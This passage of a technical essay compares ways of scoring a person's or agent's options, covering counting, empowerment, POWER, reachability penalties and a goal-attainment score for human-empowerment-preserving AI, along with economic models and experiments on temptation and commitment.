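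$$\frac{k\,(N+1)}{k+1}.$$

When we know nothing about what the person will prefer, Arrow's measure ranks menus by counting their options. With three occupations in the world, it is 2 for a menu of one, 8/3 for a menu of two and 3 for the full menu. Foster takes this result as a sign that the assumptions behind counting are unrealistic, because we usually know something about what the person will prefer.

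Action sequences that lead to the same end state count only once. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a paper on estimating empowerment with neural networks, analyses this case by counting paths. For example, an agent that moves up or down one floor at each of two steps has four action sequences, but up-down and down-up both return it to its starting floor. If it picks among the four at random, it ends there half the time and transmits only 1.5 bits. Giving the two equivalent sequences a combined probability of 1/3 makes all three end states equally likely, and the agent then transmits the maximum, $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits.

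The scores agree only on the order of menus, which isn't enough to rank actions when the agent doesn't know which menu it will get. Suppose one action leads to a menu of two end states, and another is a gamble that leads to a menu of one or a menu of four with equal probability. The average count is 2 for the first action and 2.5 for the gamble, which favours the gamble. Average empowerment is 1 bit for both. With independent uniform rewards, the average best reward is 2/3 for the first action and $(1/2+4/5)/2=0.65$ for the gamble, which favours the first action. An AI system that tried to preserve a person's options could therefore take more or less risk with them depending on which score its designers chose.

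When the journey also matters, counting can still put a floor under POWER. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), his doctoral thesis, Turner relates POWER to the number of states that an agent is sure to be able to reach in exactly $t$ steps, since it can at least go to the best of them. Suppose there are $k$ such states, the agent can stay in any of them for good, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Then

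$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)\ \ge\ \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The agent gets the best of $k$ rewards at every step from $t$ onwards, and its earlier rewards can't be negative. For state X, whose only move is to Small, this gives a lower bound on POWER of 0.6 at $\gamma=0.9$, compared with an actual value of 0.65.

In continuous spaces, counting end states can't distinguish a robot that can stop anywhere on a floor from one that can stop anywhere in half of it, because both have infinitely many. *C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to train robots to move safely, replaces the logarithm of the count with the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set. A robot that can reach 4 square metres of floor scores 2 bits, and one that can reach those and 4 more scores 3. Adding states to a set never reduces its volume, so the weak axiom still holds. The strict axiom fails because adding a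 single reachable point, such as a charging socket outside the area, adds no volume.

Even a finite world may have too many action sequences to check. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) estimates empowerment in a deterministic world by trying a sample of the sequences and counting the different states they lead to. This estimate can fall when the agent gains actions. Suppose an agent has two sequences, one leading to A and the other to B, and then gains 98 more that all lead to A. A sample of two sequences, which used to reach both states, now has only a 2 per cent chance of reaching B, although B is still just as easy for the agent to reach.

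### Reachability with a fixed list of targets

A count of possible end states can't distinguish Large from Shaky, where the agent has at most an even chance of reaching C. Reachability can, because each target contributes the highest value any policy can achieve, which may be anywhere between 0 and 1. If an agent gains plans and keeps its old ones, none of these maximums can fall, and neither can their sum or any weighted sum with fixed, nonnegative weights.

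Within a single process, reachability is also closely related to optimal value. Let $V^*_y(x)$ be the optimal value of starting in $x$ when only state $y$ is rewarded, with a reward of 1 for each step spent there. An agent gets nothing until it arrives at $y$, and from then on the best it can do is $V^*_y(y)$. Therefore

$$V^*_y(x)=R(x;y)\,V^*_y(y),$$

where $R(x;y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. Dividing by $V^*_y(y)$, which doesn't depend on where the agent starts, gives reachability. So a sum of reachabilities is an expected best choice, up to scale, with one taste for each target.

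This also means that reachability has the same start-state problem as raw optimal value. Suppose an agent in state Hub can stay there or move to state A, where it remains. An agent in state Porch can only move to Hub, and can't come back. From the next step onwards, an agent in Hub can do everything that an agent in Porch can do. But if every state is a target, undiscounted reachability is 3 for Porch (Porch, Hub and A) and only 2 for Hub (Hub and A). Porch's extra point comes from counting the state that the agent is already in. If only arrivals after at least one step count, both states score 2.

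The penalty for side effects that Krakovna and colleagues build from reachability compares the agent's state $s$ with a baseline $s'$, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\{R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\}.$$

The penalty is zero if every state is at least as reachable as it would have been, so it penalises the agent for closing off possibilities but not for opening up new ones. A related penalty, attainable utility, uses reward functions instead of target states and, in its usual form, counts differences in either direction, so it also penalises the agent for gaining options. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can decide whether to penalise gains independently of what they choose to measure.

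The number of targets on the list also matters. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases that nobody can mend. Some earlier methods tracked only whether the agent could return to one baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible and incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. A longer list can distinguish breaking one vase from breaking them all, because breaking one halves the number of arrangements of broken and unbroken vases that are still possible, while breaking all of them leaves only one. Both lists satisfy the weak inclusion axiom, but the single-target list misses most of the damage the agent can do.

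### When the list grows

Dividing by the number of targets is harmless as long as the list of targets stays the same. Suppose instead that the list starts with only A and B and grows as new possibilities appear. Someone in Small can reach both A and B, so their average undiscounted reachability is 1. Then C opens somewhere they can't get to and is added to the list. Their average drops to 2/3, although they can still do everything they could before. The same future set has received two different scores, which violates the weak axiom.

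It gets worse if each person's list contains only what that person has some chance of reaching:

| State | Chances of reaching A, B, C | Average over own list | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shaky | 1, 1, 1/2 | 5/6 | 2.5 |
| Large | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

Moving from Small to Shaky gives a person a new chance of reaching C and takes nothing away, but it lowers their average. To restore the average, they would have to give up the new option or make it certain. The average measures how reliably people reach the goals on their list, so a person with only one easy goal gets the highest possible score. A sum avoids this problem because a new goal adds its own chance of success without changing the other terms.

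Krakovna and colleagues can safely use an average within one model because they divide by the total number of states, which is the same for both states they compare. But someone who tracked a population's power over decades, adding new goals as technology made them possible, would have to use a sum or keep the original list of goals.

### Counting goals that people might not attain

Foster suggests a way to extend Pattanaik and Xu's axioms to partial options. Each option gets a degree of membership in a menu, between 0 and 1, instead of being either on the menu or off it. Foster conjectures that a ranking that satisfies the extended axioms must order menus by the sum of some increasing function of these degrees.

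The goal-attainment score introduced earlier has this form, with the degree of membership given by how attainable a goal is. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase such a score, which they describe as the effective number of goals a person can achieve. Their paper of August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives it from axioms. Let $C_g(s)$ be the discounted probability that a person in state $s$ attains goal $g$ if they pursue it. The score is

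$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

The derivation starts with axioms much like those for counting. All goals count alike, the score strictly increases whenever any $C_g$ does, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which ranks higher. A theorem of Gerard Debreu's then implies that the ranking must come from a sum of the form $\sum_g f(C_g)$, where $f$ is continuous and increasing. Adding an unattainable goal must not change the score, so $f(0)=0$. This last axiom prevents the fall from 1 to 2/3 in the earlier example.

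The next axiom favours reliability. Moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase the score. For example, a person's power goes up if their chances of attaining two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2. This forces $f$ to be strictly convex, meaning it gets steeper as the chance of success rises.

Two further axioms determine the formula. The first requires that multiplying every $C_g$ by the same discount, as a delay would, doesn't change which of two states ranks higher. This leaves only powers, $f(C)=C^\zeta$, up to scale. (Logarithms and negative powers would also preserve the ranking, but they are undefined for goals that a person can't attain.) The second requires that if a person's life has two independent parts, such as work and music, their power in the whole is the sum of their power in each. The chance of attaining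 a goal in both parts is the product of the separate chances, so the sum over goals for the whole is the product of the sums for the parts, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

When a person can attain $k$ goals for certain and no others, the score is $\log_2 k$, the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count. The parameter $\zeta$ matters when outcomes depend on chance. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes between them. At $\zeta=1$, both sums are 2. At $\zeta=2$, the value they favour, the certain outcomes still give 2, or 1 bit, but the coin tosses give $4\times(1/2)^2=1$, or 0 bits.

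This preference can reverse the order of two states when neither one's futures contain the other's. The sum is $3\times0.8^\zeta$ in Clumsy, where the agent hits its target 80 per cent of the time, and 2 in Small. Clumsy scores higher if $\zeta$ is below about 1.82, and Small scores higher above that. At $\zeta=2$ the score therefore ranks Small higher, as empowerment does, whereas POWER with uniform rewards ranks Clumsy higher.

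A person with no control can have a negative score. If the roulette wheel sends someone to one of four rooms, the sum at $\zeta=2$ is $4\times(1/4)^2=1/4$, and its base-2 logarithm gives a score of $-2$ bits. Someone locked in one room scores 0. If futures are possible end states, the first person has four times as many options but a lower score, which violates the weak axiom. If futures are probability distributions, neither person's set contains the other's.

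For distributions, the score satisfies the weak axiom if the list of goals is fixed and each $C_g$ is the best chance that any available plan offers. Adding options cannot lower that maximum, and raising it to a power, adding and taking the logarithm all preserve order. The score may not satisfy the axiom if $C_g$ comes from a model of people who plan imperfectly.

The goal score fails the strict axiom, even though it strictly increases in every $C_g$. In the earlier example, a menu with A for certain or a coin toss between B and C gained a coin toss between A and B. This raised POWER with uniform rewards but left the best chance of each single outcome unchanged. The new toss doesn't improve the chance of attaining broader goals such as "A or B" either, because the old menu already guarantees each of the three possible pairs, so the goal score stays the same. The toss is useful only to someone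 who ranks A between B and C, and a goal that is either attained or not can't express that preference.

The score also depends on how finely we divide goals. Suppose one person can attain only A, which gives a score of 0, and another can attain B and C, which gives a score of 1 bit. If we split A into three goals, such as A in spring, A in summer and A in autumn, and the first person can attain each of them for certain, that person's score rises to 1.585 bits, higher than the other's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that lists of goals can distort the score in this way, by accident or through manipulation, and suggests making every state in the model a goal of its own. That removes the separate choice of goals, but whoever builds the model still decides how many states to divide the world into. If one person's options include all of another's, the division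 can change the size of the gap between their scores but can't put the second person ahead.

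## The case that an added option can make a menu worse

Expected best choice, channel capacity and counting all treat an unused option as harmless. Yet people put savings where they can't get at them and refuse to keep biscuits in the house. People who avoid keeping biscuits expect that they would otherwise eat them against their own earlier wishes or spend the evening trying not to. Economists first studied the problem of giving in to temptation, and took nearly fifty years to build a theory that also covers the effort of resisting it.

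### Plans that come undone

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) begins with Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him up and to add more ropes if he begs for release. In Strotz's model, a person plans ahead, gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is, and can revise the plan as time passes. Suppose a pleasure has weight 1 today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. On Monday, the person compares a treat worth 6 on Tuesday with one worth 10 on Wednesday. After weighting, they are worth 3 and 4, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 6 and 5, so the person takes the smaller treat, although nothing unexpected has happened.

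Strotz proves that a person is sure to follow such plans only if every extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the early treat is worth more than the later one on both days, 3 against 2.5 on Monday and 6 against 5 on Tuesday. The discount rate $\gamma$ in POWER works this way, so the agent it describes never needs to restrict its own later options to keep to its plans.

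A person with the first set of weights who sees the problem coming can either precommit or plan consistently. Cancelling Tuesday's treat on Monday, a form of precommitment, raises the value of the future as seen from Monday from 3 to 4, so removing an option improves the menu. Strotz cites Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite low rates of return, and admits to taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, though he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. Consistent planning means discarding every plan one won't follow and choosing the best of the rest.

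For a menu $A$, let $u$ be the value of each item to the planner and $v$ its value when the time comes to choose. A consistent planner scores the menu as

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,u(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(x)\ge v(y)\ \text{for all } y\in A.$$

The later chooser picks whatever has the highest $v$, and the planner can only decide ties.

Strotz didn't think people should always bind themselves. People are also unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will pay to keep options open, as Kreps's diner does. The same person may sensibly buy both a locked savings plan and a refundable ticket.

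A defender of inclusion can answer Strotz that cancelling the treat helps the person under Monday's weights but leaves them worse off by 1 under Tuesday's. Strotz compares a person over time to many individuals with conflicting interests, and Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing an option then never makes everyone better off. Their own theory removes the conflict between selves by giving the diner a single, stable ranking of menus, and by that ranking she is better off without the hamburger.

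### The cost of resisting

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the value of a menu is

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}\,v(y).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the value of dish $x$ when it is the only one on the menu, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is at lunchtime. She compromises between the two by eating the dish with the highest $u+v$. If a different dish is the most tempting, the self-control needed to resist it lowers her utility by the difference in $v$ between the two dishes.

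Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the formula with a salad for which $(u,v)=(4,0)$, a fish dish with $(2,1)$ and a burger with $(1,4)$. The formula gives these scores:

| Menu | Dish eaten | Its long-run value $u$ | Cost of self-control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad, fish | Salad | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fish | Fish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
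| Salad, burger | Burger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Salad, fish, burger | Burger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding either the fish or the burger makes the salad menu worse, but for different reasons. The diner never eats the fish, since salad beats it by 4 to 3 on $u+v$, but she would rather not have to resist it. The burger beats salad by 5 to 4, so she eats it, and her lunch is worth 1 instead of 4. She feels no strain because she has given in to the strongest temptation on the menu.

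For a good dish $p$ and a more tempting but worse dish $q$, we can put both kinds of harm into one expression. Adding $q$ to a menu of $p$ alone lowers the score by

$$\min\{\,u(p)-u(q),\ v(q)-v(p)\,\}.$$

The first term is the diner's loss from giving in, the second is her loss from holding out, and she incurs whichever is smaller. For the fish they are 2 and 1, and for the burger 3 and 4. If we multiply all the temptation values by a large enough number, holding out always brings the larger loss, so she always gives in and the score becomes Strotz's. With these dishes, tripling $v$ is enough to make her eat the fish.

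In the terms Dekel and co-authors introduced, the diner has one taste with positive weight, $u+v$, and one with negative weight, $v$.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from an axiom they call *set betweenness*:

$$A\succsim B\ \Rightarrow\ A\succsim A\cup B\succsim B.$$

The axiom requires the combination of two menus to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. For example, salad alone scores 4, fish alone scores 2, and the two together score 3. A ranking satisfies this axiom, along with independence, continuity, completeness and transitivity, exactly when some $u$ and $v$ reproduce it. If continuity is weakened, the only other rankings allowed are those given by Strotz's score.

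The formula satisfies set betweenness. Suppose $A$ scores at least as high as $B$. If one menu supplies both the dish she would eat from the combined menu and the most tempting dish, the combined menu has that menu's score. If the dish she eats comes from $A$ and the most tempting one from $B$, she does no better than with $A$ alone, where there is no more to resist, and no worse than with $B$ alone, where there is nothing better to eat. If the dish she eats comes from $B$ and the most tempting one from $A$, the same reasoning shows that the combined score is at least $A$'s and at most $B$'s. Since $A$ scores at least as high as $B$, all three scores must then be equal.

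A diner can satisfy both set betweenness and inclusion only if she values the combination of a worse menu and a better one exactly as much as the better one. She then judges every menu by its best dish, with no temptations and no doubts about tomorrow's taste. Kreps's diner had such doubts and preferred a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone, a preference that set betweenness excludes.

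### More than one temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, only the most tempting dish on a menu affects the cost of self-control. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini think this is too restrictive, and in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) they give two examples of dieters whose behaviour the formula can't explain.

The first dieter wants to eat broccoli, which is worth 3 to her, and not chocolate cake or potato chips, which are worth 0. She is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty, and will give in if the matching snack is on the menu. Broccoli alone then scores 3, broccoli with either snack scores 1.5, and broccoli with both scores 0. This violates set betweenness, under which combining two menus that each score 1.5 cannot produce one that scores less. The violation can also arise without uncertainty, because a dieter who knows she will hold out may still find two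 snacks harder to resist than one.

The second dieter faces ice cream and low-fat frozen yogurt. Broccoli is worth 6 to her, yogurt 4 and ice cream 0, while their temptation values are 0, 6 and 8. Half the time she feels no temptation and eats whatever is best for her diet. The rest of the time she behaves as Gul and Pesendorfer's formula describes. Averaging the two cases gives:

| Menu | Score | Score with yogurt added |
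|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 6 | 5 |
| Broccoli, ice cream | 3 | 4 |

(Dekel and colleagues print 5 for the menu with all three items, but their formula gives 4, which doesn't change the ranking.) Adding yogurt makes the first menu worse because she sometimes eats it instead of broccoli, but it makes the second menu better because she sometimes eats it instead of ice cream. So whether an added option makes a menu worse can depend on what else is available.

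Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't produce this pattern. Broccoli with yogurt scores 5 and yogurt alone scores 4, so adding broccoli to yogurt is an improvement. If there were no uncertainty about temptation, she would therefore always pick broccoli over yogurt, and adding yogurt to a menu that already had broccoli could only give her one more thing to resist.

To allow for such cases, Dekel and colleagues let several temptations act at once and let the dieter be unsure which will strike:

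$$V(A)=\sum_i q_i\,\max_{x\in A}\,\Big[u(x)-\sum_{j\in J_i}\big(\max_{y\in A}v_j(y)-v_j(x)\big)\Big].$$

With probability $q_i$, she faces the set of temptations $J_i$, and the inner sum is the utility she loses by choosing $x$ in spite of them. Dekel and colleagues keep her view of what is good for her, $u$, the same in every case so that the formula doesn't also include Kreps's reason for wanting options.

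Two axioms replace set betweenness. The first is that every menu contains an item that would be at least as good alone as the whole menu. This is nearly the reverse of inclusion, which makes the whole menu at least as good as each item on it. The second starts from the idea that if adding an item improves a menu, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, the dieter must sometimes choose that item. So if the menu also has something better for her diet, she would strictly prefer to be committed to the better item.

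Commitments are also less targeted in practice than choosing a restaurant. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who commits to a minimum level of saving to avoid overspending, but is then less able to deal with the temptation to put off home repairs.

### Do people give up options they would not use?

The diner ordering the fish is a stronger challenge to inclusion than her ordering the burger, because she is worse off for having an option she doesn't choose. This case is also harder to observe, because we have to find someone who wants an option removed, give it to them anyway, and see whether they take it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, did this with 120 people in a laboratory at New York University.

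Each participant wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Their task was to watch, for up to an hour, a four-digit number that changed every second. They were asked to enter the number at five unannounced moments and earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers. Before starting, they ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice. Everyone had at least an even chance of getting the free choice, however they ranked it.

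Forty-three people, or 35.8 per cent, ranked no access first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last, compared with 7.7 per cent if everyone had ranked at random. This is the pattern of salad and fish. The share falls to 23.3 per cent if we treat two menus as tied whenever someone wouldn't give up a cent or do an extra minute of work to get the one they ranked higher. Only 2.5 per cent ranked no access first and the other two equal, as people would if they were sure of giving in.

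A ranking alone doesn't prove that resisting takes effort. A diner who eats the fish half the time, and feels no strain either way, would also value the menu of salad and fish at 3. Toussaert therefore asked people to guess whether someone with the same ranking would read the story if given the choice. All but one of the 43 guessed that the person wouldn't. Of the 27 who were given the choice themselves, only one read the story. Among the 43, those with some interest in the story offered an average of 20 cents to have it removed, and the others offered 7 cents. People who thought they might read it offered no more than those who were sure they wouldn't.

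Resisting may also have hurt performance. About 52 per cent of people without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those with the free choice. The gap is about the same size after controlling for how people had ranked the menus, but it is only marginally significant.

Of the 120 participants, 54 ranked having no access to the story above both other menus, which violates the inclusion axiom if we read the axiom as a claim about preference. But 41 ranked the free choice strictly first, so a third of the group valued keeping the option. Eight ranked the free choice last, which even set betweenness rules out. Toussaert suggests guilt as an explanation, since taking the tempting option may feel worse when one could have refused it.

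People will usually pay only small amounts for commitment. *Temptation*, a survey of the field by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), describes an experiment by Marco Casari in which 65 per cent of subjects chose a larger, later payment when both payments were far off and a smaller, earlier one when they were close. Of these, 61.5 per cent chose to commit to the larger payment when doing so was free, but only 17.9 per cent did when it cost $2. Toussaert cites a study in which 59 per cent wanted a commitment for free and almost nobody wanted it for 25 cents. In *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, however, a substantial fraction of subjects paid to remove an option that offered an immediate benefit but reduced their total earnings.

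Free information can also tempt people, which Good's theorem doesn't account for. *Information and Temptation* (2023) describes an experiment in which people could find out whether claiming a bonus had reduced a donation to charity. The answer couldn't help them with any decision, so someone who valued information only for its use wouldn't have cared whether it was on offer. Almost half of the participants had strict preferences between the menus.

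### Locked savings and gym contracts

Larger sums are at stake outside the laboratory. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from, except in an emergency, until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so clients could match any pattern of saving in the locked account by leaving their money alone in an ordinary one. Even so, 202 of the 710 clients randomly chosen to receive the offer opened a locked account.

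After a year, average savings among everyone assigned to receive the offer of a locked account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, or roughly 80 per cent of what clients had at the start. The bank's marketers visited a third group and encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts. Compared with this group, the offer added 288 pesos on average, which was not statistically significant, although it did make people about 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all. Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit, but 110 of the accounts with a chosen date reached it within the year, and the owners of 109 left the money in.

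Temptation probably explains part of this. Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose survey answers showed more impatience about immediate rewards than about later ones were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though they found no clear effect for men. But the account also came with a named savings goal and, for a small fee, a locked money box, either of which might encourage saving without removing any option. Some clients may also have wanted commitment to keep money from relatives, rather than to resist temptation.

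Later studies make it harder to treat demand for commitment as proof of temptation. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts to go to the gym. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, and it is hard to see how one person's temptations could justify both. The team found little connection between accepting a contract and being inconsistent over time. Telling people more about their own inconsistency made them less interested in the contracts, and the team estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

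*When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for defaulting on it. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set the penalties too low.

Dean's notes give an example of how that can happen. A diner values salad at 5 and a burger at 1. She thinks the burger's temptation value is 5, but it is 9. She signs a contract to pay a fine worth 2 if she eats the burger, and she expects the fine to stop her. At lunch, the burger with the fine still beats the salad by 6 to 5, so she eats it and ends up with −1 instead of the 1 she would have had without the contract. The contract replaces the burger with a more expensive one instead of removing an option, as a locked account does, so neither menu contains the other and the inclusion axiom doesn't compare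 them.

Evidence that commitments improve people's work is also less secure than it once looked. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026), published in *Psychological Science* in August, repeated Ariely and Wertenbroch's well-known study of deadlines as a remedy for procrastination and did not reproduce its results.

### Worse off or less able?

All these rankings and purchases measure how well off people expect to be with a menu, and someone can be worse off without being able to do less. Of Toussaert's 27 subjects who faced a choice they had asked not to have, 26 did the task without reading the story, as they would have with no access to it. The diner with salad and fish on her menu can still have salad for lunch, and she scores 3 instead of 4 only because the formula subtracts the discomfort of resisting the fish. A measure of power based on what she can bring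 about would give the two menus the same score, or rank the longer one higher because she could also have fish.

This reply is weaker if resisting temptation uses attention that a person needs for something else. If the difference in perfect scores in Toussaert's experiment is real, people with the story available were less able to do the task well, not just less comfortable while doing it.

It works even less well for the burger. Salad is on the menu, but the diner knows in the morning that she won't eat it. Strotz treats a person's future disobedience as a constraint, in addition to their budget, on the plans they can carry out. On that view, she can bring about only a salad lunch by going to the vegetarian restaurant and only a burger lunch by going to the other one. Neither set of outcomes contains the other, so the axiom isn't false in her case, but it doesn't rank the two restaurants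 by how much power they give her, because the printed menu lists more than she can bring about.

A model that Dean attributes to Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren makes the missing ability explicit. The diner has willpower $w$ and can eat any dish whose temptation value is within $w$ of the highest on the menu. Resisting temptation within that limit does not reduce her utility. With $w=3$ and the earlier dishes, she can eat either item from a menu of salad and fish. If the burger replaces the fish, she can eat only the burger. If the burger is added to the salad and fish instead, she can eat the fish or the burger, but no longer the salad. The inclusion axiom holds for the sets of dishes she can eat but fails for the printed menus.

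Whether she really can't eat the salad depends on what would change her choice. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the burger scores 5 and the salad 4, so she would choose the salad at lunch if it had been worth 5.5 to her in the morning instead of 4. This suggests that she can resist but doesn't at the current stakes. Under Strotz's rule, a better salad would make no difference unless it was also more tempting than the burger, so "can't" is a fair description. We could tell these cases apart by seeing whether she still chooses the burger when the stakes are higher, but not from a single choice.

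In the morning, she loses nothing by having both restaurants to choose from. As Dean emphasises, temptation in this theory arises when someone chooses from a menu, not when they choose between menus. With both restaurants open, she goes to the vegetarian one and scores 4, while a diner who can only go to the other scores 1. Inclusion therefore holds for her choice of restaurants even though it fails for her choice of dishes. The bank in the Philippines likewise added a locked account to its clients' options without taking any away, and 508 of the 710 clients ignored it.

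## Best choice or average choice

A longer menu can score lower, even when nothing on it is tempting, if the score averages over the options instead of taking the best one. Suppose C is worth 0 under every goal, while A and B keep their independent uniform rewards. An agent that picks at random gets 1/2 on average in Small and $(1/2+1/2+0)/3=1/3$ in Large. The expected value of the best choice is 2/3 in both states, because C is never better than A or B.

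POWER is an average too, yet it respects inclusion. The difference lies in what the score averages over.

### Which averages preserve inclusion

For a set $F$ of futures, POWER combines two averages and a maximum:

$$M(F)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,\max_{f\in F}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim f}[R(y)]\,\Big].$$

Here $y$ is a state drawn according to the share of time that future $f$ spends in each state. The inner average accounts for chance within a single future, so adding another future doesn't change it. The maximum picks the best future for the goal $R$. Only after this choice do Turner and colleagues take the outer average, which is over goals and uses the same weights for every menu.

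The general rule is that an average preserves inclusion if its weights don't depend on the menu. Let $m_R(F)$ be any score for a single goal that never falls when the menu grows, and let the weights $w_R$ be fixed and nonnegative. If $F'\subseteq F$, then

$$\sum_R w_R\,m_R(F')\ \le\ \sum_R w_R\,m_R(F),$$

because the inequality holds for each goal separately. Taking the best option is one such $m_R$.

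When we average over the menu's own options, the weights have to change as the menu does. They add up to 1, so whatever share $q$ goes to a new option $c$ comes out of the shares of the others. If the others shrink in proportion and the old average was $\bar u$, the new average is

$$(1-q)\,\bar u+q\,u(c)\;=\;\bar u+q\,\big(u(c)-\bar u\big).$$

The score falls whenever the new option is worth less than the old average and gets any share. For the random chooser in Large, the new option's share $q$ is 1/3, and the change is $\tfrac13(0-\tfrac12)=-\tfrac16$. Average reachability over a growing list of goals falls for the same reason.

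We can also swap the order of the maximum and the average over goals, which describes an agent that must choose before it learns its goal. The score is then the highest average reward of any one option. Adding options never lowers this score, so it satisfies the weak axiom. But with independent uniform rewards, Small and Large both score 1/2, because flexibility has no value to an agent that must choose first.

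If inclusion must hold for each goal separately, best choice is the only way of choosing from a menu that satisfies it. Suppose we score a menu by the average payoff of whatever the agent picks, however it picks. A menu with one option scores what that option is worth. By inclusion, a larger menu must score at least as much as its best option would alone. An average can't exceed the best item in it, so the two scores must be equal, and the agent must always pick a best option.

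Averaging over goals can hide some of an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent picks the best option nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random. If C has the same uniform reward as A and B, the agent's average payoff rises from 0.65 in Small to 0.725 in Large. If C is always worth 0, the average payoff falls from 0.65 to about 0.633. So a score for an imperfect agent may satisfy inclusion under one distribution over goals and violate it under another, which can't happen with best choice. How closely real agents approximate best choice is a separate, empirical question.

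### Softmax choice and its two scores

*Softmax*, also called logit, is a common model of imperfect choice. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is what the option is worth. (Dividing $u$ by a number called the temperature, which is 1 here, makes choices more or less random.) An agent whose only option is worth 1 gets 1. If it gains a second option worth 0, it picks the first with probability $e/(e+1)\approx0.731$, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.731.

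Economists who use this model usually score the menu differently, by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

$$L(A)=\log\sum_{x\in A}e^{u(x)}.$$

This *log-sum-exp* score rises from 1 to 1.313 in the same example. Every new option adds a positive term to the sum, so the score satisfies even the strict inclusion axiom for lists of options.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) explain the reasoning behind the second score in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*. In their model, each option's worth gets a random boost or penalty at the time of choice, which the agent can see but an outside analyst can't. If these shocks are independent and follow the bell-like extreme-value distribution, an agent that always takes the best option after the shocks will choose with softmax probabilities. Its expected payoff, including the shocks, is the log-sum-exp score. This score is therefore the expected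 value of the best choice, with the shocks corresponding to Kreps's unforeseen tastes.

Both scores describe an agent that takes the option worth 0 about 27 per cent of the time. The menu is worth 0.731 if we treat those choices as errors and 1.313 if we treat them as changes of mood. The difference, 0.582, is the entropy of the agent's choice, measured with natural logarithms. In general, the log-sum-exp score is the expected payoff plus this entropy. We can't tell which number to use by watching the agent choose from this menu. Fudenberg and Strzalecki avoid this problem by also looking at which menus people select for later choices.

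A generalisation of the model subtracts a penalty, $\kappa\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of options. The usual model has $\kappa=0$. At $\kappa=1$, the score becomes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials, so it averages over the menu again.

| Menu | Expected payoff | Log-sum-exp | With penalty, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add an option worth 0 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
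| Add a copy of the first instead | 1 | 1.693 | 1 |
| Add 100 options worth 0 instead | 0.026 | 4.632 | 0.017 |

The last row shows how far apart the scores can get. An agent with one good option and a hundred worthless ones picks the good one less than 3 per cent of the time, yet its log-sum-exp score is more than four times what it was with the good option alone. That increase makes sense if the agent might come to love any of the hundred, but not if the score is meant to measure what an error-prone agent can achieve.

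The copy also causes a problem, raising the log-sum-exp score by $\log 2\approx0.693$ because it has its own shock in the model. But someone in the mood for a red ticket is surely in the mood for an identical one, and if the two shocks are always the same, the copy adds nothing. The copy also leaves the menu's hull unchanged, so if futures are hulls, log-sum-exp breaks the weak axiom by giving equal sets different scores.

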